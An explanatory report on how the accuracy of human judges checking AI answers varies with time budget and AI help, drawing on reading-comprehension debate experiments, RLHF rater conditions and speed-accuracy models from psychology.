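# How Human Judges' Accuracy Changes with the Time They Are Given, With and Without AI Help

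## What judge accuracy and time budget mean, and how studies measure them

People often have to decide whether an AI system's answer is correct, and they usually have to decide quickly. More time to check the answer, say an hour instead of 90 seconds, ought to help, but only experiments can show how much. The same is true of AI help, such as a recommendation, an explanation or an argument to read alongside the answer. Few experiments have varied time and AI help together, so any account of how they combine is partly inference.

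Judges' accuracy under time limits matters to companies that build AI systems because they rely on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one in the time available will reward some of the wrong ones, and the model will learn to produce more of them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, that human feedback will have to stay accurate even when AI systems match or exceed experts.

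*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) covers the choices involved in designing training on human feedback, including whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, how to check the ratings and how to combine them when raters disagree. Designers must also decide how long raters get per item, and employers have sometimes allowed very little time. In 2023, people rating answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Two years later, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian that one rater of Google's Gemini models had her time cut from 30 minutes to 15 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. The article is reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).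 Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so nearly all of the lost time would have been spent checking. Google replied, as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would make Google's measurements of its products less accurate without affecting training.

Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that time saved with AI means little until it is compared with the errors missed in the faster work. Plotting accuracy against time makes that comparison.

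### Judges, budgets and the chance level

The judge is the person who decides which answer is correct, or whether an AI's answer is correct. Some researchers, including Kenton and colleagues, use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper and faster. Their results can be evidence of which kind of help works best, but hardly of how time affects human accuracy.

The time budget is the time a judge may spend on one question. The time spent is how long the judge actually takes, which can be much less. Reports on rating work often give one figure without the other. The rater instructions in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) give an expected time of two to five minutes for a typical item. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) reports a measured time, a median of 82.3 seconds per example for the 64 people who rated feedback on stories. The gap between budget and time spent complicates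 every experiment on time, because minutes that judges leave unused cannot improve their answers.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. A judge who guesses blindly is right 50% of the time with two options and 25% of the time with four, so scores on the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. A rough way to convert between them is to assume that the judge knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, so that accuracy with *m* options is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. A score of 48% with four options then gives a *k* of about 0.31, which corresponds to a score of about 65% with two. This conversion is only a guide, because real judges can often rule out an option without knowing the answer.

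Measured accuracy also varies by chance. If judges are only guessing, their score on 200 judgments will fall between about 43% and 57% in 19 experiments out of 20. An experimenter needs thousands of judgments at each time budget to detect a gain of three percentage points from an extra minute.

### QuALITY

Several of the experiments on judging take their questions from QuALITY, a reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test language models. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The stories run to about 5,000 words, according to *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which reused them in a debate experiment with a 90-second budget. Twenty-two hired writers, most of them with a background in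 literature or teaching, wrote the questions, each with four options. They earned a bonus for every question that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not.

The hurried and the careful readers came from one pool of 45 crowd workers who had passed a reading test. A hurried worker first read the question and answer options, without a time limit and without seeing the story. Pressing a button showed the story and started a 45-second countdown. The worker could skim or search for keywords for 40 seconds before the story disappeared, leaving five seconds to choose an answer. A blank counted as wrong. Five people answered each question this way, and they were right 48.2% of the time.

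Workers with no time limit read the whole text and then answered all 20 questions about it, which took about 50 to 60 minutes by their own estimates. Individually, they matched the final answer key 91.2% of the time, but that figure is slightly too high because their own votes helped to make the key. To avoid this bias, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new readers, three per question, and the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. A majority of three is usually more accurate than its average member, so a single careful reader probably scores around 90%.

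Time accounts for only part of the gap between 48% and about 90%. Workers improved at the 45-second task with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, with no extra time. The questions also contain hints. The best 2021 language model that Pang and colleagues trained to answer without seeing any story scored 43.3%. The hurried readers' accuracy may therefore have come more from the wording of the options than from their 40 seconds with the text.

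Half of the collection, 3,360 questions out of 6,737, is labeled "hard", which means that at least three of the five hurried readers got the question wrong. Their accuracy on these questions under the 45-second limit is therefore at most 40%. Some questions surely got the label because those five readers were unlucky, and a new group of hurried readers would do somewhat better. Debate experiments tend to use the hard half, so their unaided judges face questions selected because hurried readers got them wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) kept only hard questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. It also cut the four options to two, keeping the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers most often named as the best distractor.

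The reading time per question depends on how many questions share a story. The short task took 11 to 12 minutes for ten questions, so 100 questions would take about two hours and produce about 52 errors. Without a limit, 100 questions on five stories took four to five hours and produced about nine errors. The extra time is worthwhile in that case, but a judge who got only one question per story would need about 35 hours for the reading alone to answer 100 questions.

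### How much of a story fits into a time budget

Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. The experiment in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* found a rate of 252. At 240 words a minute, a reader needs about 21 minutes for a 5,000-word story and reads 360 words, about 7% of it, in 90 seconds.

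The last column of the table is based on a deliberately crude model. The model assumes that the answer depends on one passage, that the judge starts reading at a random point, and that a judge who does not find the passage guesses between two options.

| Time with the story | Words read | Share of the story | Accuracy in the crude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 160 | 3% | 52% |
| 90 seconds | 360 | 7% | 54% |
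| 5 minutes | 1,200 | 24% | 62% |
| 10 minutes | 2,400 | 48% | 74% |
| 21 minutes | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, so the full story takes them 16 to 25 minutes. They can also skim. Brysbaert quotes an older estimate of 450 words a minute for skimming, and at that speed they would cover about 13% of the story in 90 seconds, with poorer understanding. A keyword search can take them straight to the right page. With four options, the crude model predicts a score of 27% for the hurried QuALITY readers, but they scored 48%, so hints and searching helped them far more than plain reading did.

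### Kinds of AI help

AI help means anything an AI gives the judge. The simplest form is a recommendation, which is the AI's answer alone. An explanation adds reasons or evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for instance, raters checking facts could consult an AI assistant's search results, website quotations and reasoning, any of which might contain mistakes.

Studies present arguments to judges in several ways. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues run it once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so the adviser is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it believes is right. In debate, two debaters, human or AI, argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to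 More Truthful Answers* (2024), used three-round debates in which each debater could read and attack the opponent's earlier arguments. These arrangements remain standard, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with a judge who answers alone. It also tests a version in which the judge sees the adviser's answer without any argument for it, which separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the argument.

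Debaters and advisers often support their arguments with snippets, which are short quotations from the source text. Parrish and colleagues allowed up to three per argument, each at most 250 characters long. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges could not open the story, but software marked quotations that matched its text as verified. Such checks expose invented quotations but not ones that mislead because the debater left out the next sentence.

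Reading the help uses up part of a judge's time budget. Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read. Two 500-character arguments, each with two full-length snippets, total roughly 330 words and take more than 80 seconds. A judge with a 90-second budget who read them all would have almost no time left for the story.

Deciding whether help is worth having also requires knowing AI-only accuracy, which is how often the AI's own answer is right with no human involved. A judge who copies every recommendation matches that accuracy without spending any time. In consultancy, a judge who always copies the adviser is right 50% of the time, whatever the adviser's ability, because the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In debate, there is no single answer to copy. Over-reliance is giving the same answer as the AI when the AI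 is wrong.

Judges may also use AI on their own initiative. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors who work on improving OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do it. An experimenter who describes a group of judges as unaided therefore has to verify that they didn't use AI.

### The shapes an accuracy curve can take

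An accuracy curve plots accuracy against time for one kind of judge, one kind of question and one kind of help. With two answer options, it normally starts near 50%, or somewhat higher if the options contain hints. In the simplest case, accuracy rises by the same amount every minute, as in the crude model above, where it rises about 2.4 percentage points a minute until the story ends.

Diminishing returns are more common in theories of choice. A standard model in psychology assumes that the judge collects small, noisy pieces of evidence for one option or the other. The useful evidence grows in proportion to time *t*, while the noise grows only with its square root, so accuracy after time *t* is Φ(*c*√*t*). Here Φ is the area under the normal bell curve to the left of a value, and *c* measures how informative each minute is. A judge who reaches 60% after one minute would reach 69% after four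 minutes, 84% after 16 and 98% after 64. The first minute adds ten points to the 50% expected from guessing, while the last 48 minutes add only about 0.3 points each on average.

A plateau is the level beyond which more time no longer raises accuracy. The formula assumes that new evidence keeps arriving, so accuracy keeps rising toward 100%, but a story contains a limited amount of evidence. A judge who has finished the story can reread it, but misreadings and ambiguous questions will still cause some errors. The accuracy of careful QuALITY readers suggests a plateau of around 90% on that test. A curve can also flatten because judges submit their answers before time runs out.

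A reversal is a range of time budgets over which more time lowers accuracy. This can happen when the judge gets tired, starts to doubt a sound first impression, or studies a skilled argument for the wrong answer and finds it more convincing as time passes. In the formula, *c* becomes negative.

AI help can raise the whole curve of accuracy against time, as a well-chosen snippet might by sparing every judge the same search. It can make the curve steeper if arguments direct judges to the pages worth checking, so that each extra minute improves accuracy more. It can flatten the curve if judges accept a recommendation at once and do little with the remaining time. Misleading help can lower the curve.

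These effects can mix, and then whether the help improves accuracy depends on the time budget. In an invented example, a judge working alone scores 60% with 90 seconds, 75% with five minutes and 90% with an hour, and the AI is right 80% of the time. A judge who always copies the AI gains 20 points at 90 seconds and five points at five minutes, but loses ten points at an hour. An experiment that tested only the 90-second budget would show a large benefit, but not whether the help had raised the whole curve or only flattened it.

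## The view that accuracy rises with time and then levels off

For more than a century, psychologists have measured how accuracy depends on time, mostly with choices that take about a second. Accuracy tends to stay at the guessing level for a moment, climb steeply and then level off. On this view, the accuracy of a person checking an AI's answer follows a similar curve, but over minutes.

Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first measurement of this kind to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by how long each had taken and found that accuracy varied systematically with response time.

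Later experimenters made people hurry or slow down, most simply by telling them to. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* (2014), 13 people did a visual task with moving images and were told sometimes to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. They were right 90% of the time when told to be fast, taking 498 milliseconds on average, and 98% of the time when told to be accurate, taking 593 milliseconds, so they made about four-fifths fewer errors when they took less than a tenth of a second longer.

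Instructing people how cautious to be gives only a few points on the curve. According to Heitz, people can keep about three levels of caution distinct, and they tend to drift back to their natural pace. Deadlines allow finer control and resemble the time budgets that judges get.

### The response-signal method

Researchers get still finer control by deciding exactly when people answer. In a response-signal experiment, a person sees an image or a word and must answer as soon as a tone sounds, after an interval the experimenter has chosen. In the version that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes, the person has at most 300 milliseconds to answer. Researchers usually discard answers that come too early or too late. If the interval varies unpredictably, people cannot plan to be quick on one question and careful on the next. Accuracy at each interval gives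 one point on the curve. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (2023) explains that researchers favor the method because it sets response times directly.

The psychologist A. V. Reed developed the response-signal method in 1973 to test a rival explanation of why slower answers are more accurate. According to the "fast guess" theory, people either guess at once or think the question through, and hurrying only increases the share of guesses. Average accuracy would then rise in a straight line with average time, even though nobody gained anything from an intermediate amount of thought. Response signals rule out instant guesses because people have to wait for a tone before answering. Reed found that accuracy still rose with time.

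Something like fast guessing could still affect paid raters. If half of them give up on a hard question and guess, their average accuracy drops, and giving them more time might raise it mainly because more of them would try.

The response-signal method has weaknesses. When the tone comes late, people may have already decided and held their answer back, so the recorded time can overstate the time they needed. They also have to listen for the tone while they decide. Heitz describes a study by Dambacher and Hübner that used both response signals and ordinary deadlines with the same people on the same task. The two curves agreed closely, though accuracy was somewhat lower with response signals. That agreement matters here because a judge with a time budget works under a deadline and can answer early.

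### The usual curve and a worked example

The standard equation for the curve comes from Wayne Wickelgren, who published his paper on speed and accuracy in 1977 while he was a professor at the University of Oregon, according to Columbia University's *Wayne Wickelgren*. For times later than *t*₀, it is

*d′*(*t*) = *L*(1 − e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

and before *t*₀ it is zero.

*d′* (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well a person can tell correct answers from wrong ones. It assumes that each answer gives the person some impression of correctness, and that these impressions vary. *d′* is the average impression of correct answers minus the average impression of wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions. A value of zero means that the person cannot tell them apart. Psychologists prefer *d′* to percent correct because a habit of calling answers correct does not change it.

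Here *t* is the time the person has had, and *t*₀ is the time that passes before any useful evidence arrives, which for a judge includes reading the question. *L* is the level that *d′* approaches with unlimited time, and *b* is the rate at which it approaches that level. Every 1/*b* seconds, the remaining gap between *d′* and *L* shrinks by about 63%.

A judge who chooses between two answers forms an impression of each and picks the answer that made the stronger one. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of one impression, so the judge is right with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is again the area under the normal curve. A judge who has to say whether a single answer is correct has only one impression to use, and can be right at most Φ(*d′*/2) of the time if half the answers are correct. With *d′* at 1.5, a judge comparing two answers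 scores 86%, while an equally skilled judge assessing one answer scores at most 77%. Experiments that show two answers side by side will therefore overstate how well judges would do at checking one.

In an invented example, a judge chooses between two options, with *L* = 1.5, *b* = 1/60 per second and *t*₀ = 20 seconds. After 60 seconds, *d′* is 1.5 × (1 − e^(−40/60)), or about 0.73, which gives 70% correct. Accuracy rises to 77% after 90 seconds and 81% after 120 seconds, and levels off at 86%. Going from 60 to 90 seconds adds seven points, the next 30 seconds add four, and any further time adds at most about five.

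Gains this small are hard to measure. In this example, an experimenter needs about 250 independent judgments at each time budget to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 120 seconds, and about 1,800 at each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 90 and 120 seconds. A small pilot with budgets of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, like one covered in the next section, could easily miss the difference between the two longer budgets even if accuracy was still rising.

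Measuring the whole curve can also change what an experimenter concludes about people. Heitz and Engle asked people with high and low working memory to name a letter surrounded by distracting letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. When the distracting letters conflicted with the right answer, both groups started at chance and reached about the same plateau, but accuracy rose more slowly in the group with low working memory. An experiment with a single intermediate deadline would have shown only that this group did worse.

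In these terms, an AI summary that saves the judge some reading would lower *t*₀, and a pointer to the right passage would raise *b*. Neither would help a judge with unlimited time. Only help that raises *L*, such as knowledge the judge lacks, would improve accuracy at the plateau.

### The diffusion model

Wickelgren's equation only describes the curve. *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) offered an explanation, the diffusion model, which is still one of the main theories of quick choices. The square-root formula in the previous section comes from this model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero. If the experimenter demands an answer at time *t*, the person chooses whichever answer the total favors at that moment.

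If *v* is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time and *s* is the size of the noise, then the constant *c* in the square-root formula is *v*/*s*. Accuracy does not level off below 100%, because the noise eventually averages out.

Ratcliff obtained a plateau by letting the strength of the evidence differ between questions. Suppose that it follows a normal curve with mean *v* and standard deviation *h*. A question with unusually weak or misleading evidence stays that way for as long as the person looks, so this variation does not average out. Accuracy across all questions becomes

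Φ(*v*√*t* / √(*s*² + *h*²*t*))

At short times the noise *s* dominates, and accuracy rises with the square root of time. At long times the term with *h* dominates, and accuracy approaches Φ(*v*/*h*).

That ceiling is the share of questions on which the evidence favors the correct answer. With unlimited time, the person follows the evidence on every question, so the remaining errors are on questions where the evidence favors a wrong answer. This can happen on a reading question if a wrong option repeats a striking phrase from the story, or if the deciding sentence is easy to misread.

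More time lowers accuracy on questions whose evidence points to the wrong answer. In the invented example, the ceiling of 86% would mean that 14% of the questions are misleading in this way. Suppose the diffusion model has the same ceiling, the same 20-second start and the same 70% accuracy at one minute. On a moderately misleading question, where the evidence points to the wrong answer with strength *h*/2, accuracy would be about 39% after one minute, 33% after two and 23% after five. Average accuracy over all questions would rise throughout, but an experimenter who tested only misleading questions would find that accuracy fell with time.

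Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, ask whether the variation represented by *h* is random or follows systematic differences between trials. This matters for judging because, if people could predict which questions mislead, they could stop spending extra minutes on them and look for other evidence.

Ratcliff tested the model on a later experiment by Reed, in which people memorized one, two or four letters and then saw a test letter. When a signal came, between 7 and 4,104 milliseconds later, they had to say whether they had memorized that letter. Ratcliff had already fixed *s* and *h* when fitting other memory experiments, so he could not adjust the curve's shape to suit Reed's data, but it still fitted them closely. With his values of 0.08 for *s* and 0.18 for *h*, a person reaches 71% of the final *d′* within 0.2 seconds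 of the start of the process and 91% within a second.

Ratcliff calculated that memorizing more letters also lowers accuracy. A *d′* of 1.85 with one letter falls to about 1.5 with two and about 1.2 with four, because each additional letter is another chance of a false match. A judge searching a long story for support may have a similar problem, since every irrelevant page is another chance to find something that seems to fit.

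People usually decide for themselves when to stop. In the diffusion model, they stop when the evidence they have accumulated reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Closer boundaries give quicker answers but more errors. In Ratcliff's calculations, moving the boundaries closer together made answers 300 milliseconds faster and raised the error rate from 2% to 18%. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) shows that harder questions lower the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate change how much evidence people require. More recent work still attributes the effect of haste mainly to the boundaries, according to *The samplr package* (2026).

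The model therefore implies that extra time raises scores only for judges who would otherwise have run out of time. A judge who reaches a decision boundary after 50 seconds will submit the same answer whether the limit is 90 seconds or 10 minutes, unless the longer limit makes that judge more cautious.

To learn how time affects accuracy, an experimenter has to assign judges different amounts of it. Comparing judges who happened to answer quickly with judges who happened to answer slowly doesn't work, because questions with weak evidence take longer and produce more errors. In simulations for *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014), variation in the strength of the evidence was enough to make accuracy decline steadily as answers got slower. A company that logged its raters' times might see the same pattern and conclude that its slowest raters were the worst, when they might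 have had the hardest items.

### How far the laws disagree beyond the first minutes

Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, analyzed a wide variety of tasks and found another law, a straight-line relation between response time and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so a score of 80% means odds of four to one. If the line continued indefinitely, each extra minute would multiply the odds by the same factor and accuracy would approach 100%.

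The table compares the three laws, each fitted to the same invented judge, who scores 50% at 20 seconds and 70% at 60 seconds. The exponential curve is Wickelgren's equation with the values used above, and the diffusion model has the same ceiling.

| Time | Exponential curve | Diffusion model | Pew's straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90 seconds | 77% | 74% | 81% |
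| 2 minutes | 81% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 minutes | 85% | 81% | over 99% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 83% | over 99% |
| No limit | 86% | 86% | 100% |

At 90 seconds the laws' predictions differ by only seven points, which an experiment with a few hundred judgments could miss. At five minutes they differ by almost 20. Even the exponential curve and the diffusion model, which level off at the same accuracy, imply that judges should stop at different times. Under the exponential curve, going from two minutes to ten adds five points, nearly all of them by the five-minute mark. Under the diffusion model it adds seven, and a judge who stopped at ten minutes would still be almost three points below the ceiling. Short experiments therefore cannot settle how much a judge would gain from much more time.

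### From seconds to minutes

Most of the evidence for these laws comes from tasks much quicker than checking an answer. According to *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, researchers designed the diffusion model for choices that take less than about 1.5 seconds on average. Fitting Ratcliff's memory curve to the invented judge requires raising the ratio *s*²/*h*² from 0.2 seconds to about 129 seconds, a factor of roughly 650. The theory allows this, but the memory experiments provide no evidence for it.

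People also get evidence differently when they read. Someone comparing two lines gets useful information continuously from the first glance, while someone looking for one fact in a story may learn nothing useful for four minutes and then find the answer in a single sentence. That reader's accuracy on that question jumps from near chance to near certainty. Averaging over many questions can still produce a smooth curve, because the deciding sentences are in different places. The curve's shape will depend on where those sentences are and how well people search for them, and will have little to do with noise averaging out.

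On the longer time scale, hurried readers score 65% on the QuALITY reading test and careful readers score 93%, after the rough conversion to two options. These scores correspond to a *d′* of about 0.56 and 2.12. Accuracy on reading questions can clearly rise a lot as people go from glimpsing a text to reading it.

The two scores cannot show where the rise slows down. Suppose *d′* starts at zero when the story appears and follows the exponential curve up to 2.12. The curve then needs a rate of about 1/130 per second to pass through the hurried readers' score, and it predicts a score of 91% after five minutes.

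However, the hurried readers probably did not start at zero, because the options contain hints. The score of the language model that answered without the stories converts to a *d′* of about 0.44. If people can use the same hints, 40 seconds with the story added only about 0.12 to their *d′*. The rate is then about 1/520 per second, and the curve predicts 80% accuracy after five minutes. The same two measurements are therefore consistent with a judge whose accuracy has nearly levelled off after five minutes or one who can still gain 13 points, depending on what readers could work out before they read the story.

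Someone who skims at 450 words a minute finishes the story in about 11 minutes instead of 21 but understands less, so their accuracy would probably rise faster and level off lower. They might well be more accurate than a careful reader after ten minutes but less accurate after half an hour.

Practice can also raise accuracy. The hurried QuALITY workers improved by about 13 points from their first round to their last, after their scores are converted to two options. That is more than the 11 points the invented judge gains when the budget doubles from one minute to two. If an experimenter started everyone on short budgets and then moved them to longer ones, practice would look like an effect of time. Heitz therefore recommends presenting deadlines in random order, ideally more than once each.

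These results support the view that accuracy rises with time and then levels off at a high level for people who can and do read the text. They give much less support to any particular formula for how accuracy rises before it levels off.

### Two-response experiments

The main challenge to the idea that more time improves accuracy comes from psychologists who study reasoning. They ask people to answer the same question twice, first as fast as possible and then with as much time as they like. Valerie Thompson and her colleagues introduced this design, and Bence Bago and Wim De Neys later changed it to allow less thought before the first answer. If accuracy depends on deliberation, the second answer should often correct the first.

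*Adieu Bias* (2024) describes a typical procedure. Before each problem, participants briefly saw a grid of nine squares with four dots in it and had to remember the pattern. They then had three seconds to answer the problem. Deliberate reasoning needs working memory, so remembering the dots should make people rely on intuition. After answering, they picked the pattern they had seen from four options, then answered the same problem again slowly.

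Many of these experiments use base-rate problems. In a made-up example, a group contains 995 accountants and five poets, and one member, chosen at random, is dreamy and loves words. Participants are asked whether this person is more likely to be an accountant or a poet. The description suggests a poet, but accountants outnumber poets so heavily that "accountant" is the better answer. Experimenters count anyone who says "poet" as having followed the stereotype and ignored the numbers.

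*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) reports that, in the large majority of cases, people whose final answer to such problems was correct had already given that answer the first time. On the older theory, they would have started with the intuitive wrong answer and then corrected it by thinking. Time pressure and memory tasks reduced the share of correct answers only slightly. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018) reports that people under these conditions still accepted valid inferences more often than invalid ones, which suggests that some logical judgments are available almost at once.

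The second answer can still raise accuracy when most people who end up right were right at first. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 initially get a problem right. Given more time, two of them abandon the correct answer, and seven of the 60 who were wrong switch to it, so the final score is 45. Of those 45 people, 38 (84%) were right from the start. An accuracy curve shows the net gain of five points, while the researchers' argument about intuition rests on the 84%.

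If judging were like these problems, accuracy would start high and rise slowly, and judges would reach most of their eventual accuracy within seconds. A company could then cut its raters' time heavily with little loss of accuracy. Asking raters to reconsider would also help little, since most who were wrong would stay wrong.

Those who think deliberation matters have several replies, one of which is that the first answer may not be purely intuitive. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have no established threshold for how little time or how much mental load rules out deliberation. One of its experiments allowed six seconds for the first rating and made participants remember a pattern of four crosses. The next allowed 5.5 seconds and used a harder pattern of five crosses. These limits are several times longer than accuracy takes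 to level off in Reed's letter task. Some participants may therefore have done useful thinking before the first answer, in which case the experiments measured only the period after their accuracy had levelled off.

Critics have also questioned the problems themselves, and *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* lists two of their objections. One is that the versions in which intuition and logic conflict differ in content or format from the versions without conflict, which makes the comparison unfair. Another is that many wrong answers come from misunderstanding the problem, before intuition and logic can conflict. If so, a second look will help only people who reread the problem afresh, and the two-response design does little to make them do so.

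Asking for two answers may discourage people from reconsidering, because they have just committed to one answer and the easiest thing is to repeat it. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) had participants enter the first answer that came to mind, then take as much time as they wanted to reflect before giving a final one. People who have unlimited time from the start, and no earlier answer to defend, might use that time better. A fair estimate of the value of time would compare their answers with the final answers of people who first gave a quick one.

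The reply most relevant to judges is that a base-rate problem shows people all the evidence they need from the start. It fits in a few lines, and the second period gives people more time to think about the same information. A judge with a story gets new information on each page, and intuition cannot supply facts from pages the judge has not read. The hurried QuALITY readers had plenty of intuitions about the options, but they still scored far below the careful readers.

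The two sets of findings are compatible if the value of extra time depends mainly on what the judge can look at. Judges who can open the source should gain a good deal from extra time, at least until they find the relevant passage, while those who can only reread the question and answers should gain much less.

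## The view that extra minutes add little when people judge hard reading questions

Extra time made little visible difference in two experiments at New York University in 2022, where judges answered questions about QuALITY stories under time limits. Judges had 90 seconds per question in one experiment and five minutes in the other, and a pilot for the first tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The experiments were mainly meant to test whether opposing arguments help a judge. But the story was on the screen, so if time helps mainly when judges can open the source, the gain should have been clear. The view these results suggest is that people get most of what they can from a long text in about a minute, and more minutes add little unless someone shows them where to look.

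### Ninety seconds with a story

Parrish and colleagues ran the earlier experiment, which they called single-turn because each side made its case only once. No AI took part. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories in full and wrote arguments, each supporting one answer option with snippets. A writer earned 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer the writer had argued for and 50 cents when a judge chose an incorrect one, which gave writers good reason to make wrong answers look right.

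The judges chose between the correct answer and one of the three wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues wanted a tempting wrong option, so they kept one if at least three of the five hurried readers in the original QuALITY data had picked it, or if more than half of the careful readers had named it the best distractor. In about half of the questions, the same option met both conditions.

The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had scored above 90% on a test with short passages. They could read the question and both options without a time limit. They then pressed a button that started a 90-second timer and revealed the whole story, which they could search. The three conditions showed them the story alone, the story with snippets, or the story with snippets and arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the story. When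 the timer ran out, everything but the question and options disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to answer. They could submit earlier, and they learned immediately whether they were right. Each worker rotated through the three conditions over three rounds but never saw the same question twice.

The table shows the share of correct answers, split by how the wrong option qualified, and the median time from starting the timer to submitting.

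| What the judge saw | Wrong option met both conditions | Tempted hurried readers only | Tempted careful readers only | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 57 seconds |

Snippets raised accuracy by about five points in the largest group of questions, and judges who had them finished 15 seconds sooner. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy slightly in all three groups. The released data contain about 1,470 questions, and three workers judged each one in each condition, so the largest group has roughly 2,200 judgments per condition. With that many judgments, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than three points. The gain from snippets is probably real, but the 1.6-point loss from arguments could be due to chance.

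One comparison in these data is weaker evidence that extra time helps than it looks. On questions where at least three of five hurried readers had chosen the tempting wrong option, those readers were right at most 40% of the time. The new judges, who had 90 seconds with the story instead of 40, scored about 70% on such questions. However, they also chose between two options instead of four, and some of the questions had qualified only because the first readers were unlucky. Parrish and colleagues had no convincing explanation for the pattern.

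### Slow workers and fast workers

Most judges submitted before the 90 seconds were up, including those who had only the story. Parrish and colleagues found no significant correlation in any condition between judges' average time and their accuracy, though there was a faint positive trend among judges who saw arguments.

This supports the view that time matters little, but only weakly, because it compares different people. A worker who is good at choosing search terms may find the passage in 40 seconds, while a weaker one looks for 80 seconds and then guesses. Both might do better with more time, and the correlation between time and accuracy across workers would still be zero. Workers did differ consistently in skill, as those who scored well with the story alone also tended to score well with snippets and arguments (a correlation of 0.43).

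*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports different relationships between time and accuracy depending on the comparison. Its participants checked AI suggestions for ten tables. The time a person took was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, and right and wrong annotations both took 55 seconds on average. Across the tables, apart from two outliers, accuracy was slightly lower where people spent longer, as one would expect if harder tables took more time. But after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the version of the task each person got, people who spent longer were more accurate. They left fewer AI errors uncorrected but made more unnecessary corrections. None of these comparisons measures the effect of giving the same person more time.

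Pay may also explain why judges stopped early. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which comes to $16.40 an hour for someone who is right 65% of the time and takes 90 seconds per question. At that rate, 30 seconds of work are worth almost 14 cents. Spending another 30 seconds on a question therefore pays only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by about 34 percentage points, assuming another question is waiting. Few judges could expect that much from a second look at a story. The workers still seem to have been trying, since about one task in ten was a check that an attentive person could answer in the time allowed, and the typical worker got 89% of these right.

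Hurried judges also seem to have relied on the amount of support for an option. When arguments were shown, each additional snippet raised the share of judges who chose that option by 4.2 points, and every ten additional words of argument raised it by 1.2 points. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favoring longer arguments did not make judges more accurate. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not, but accuracy did not differ between workers who said they read the arguments and those who did not.

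### The pilot with three time limits

The main experiment gave every judge 90 seconds, so only the pilot, which varied the limit, could in principle show the effect of more or less time. While the writers were still producing arguments, Parrish and colleagues had a separate group of 55 workers judge them, five to a question. All questions in the first round had a 60-second limit. Several workers complained that this was too short to get through the arguments, so half of the questions in the second round had 90 seconds. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120.

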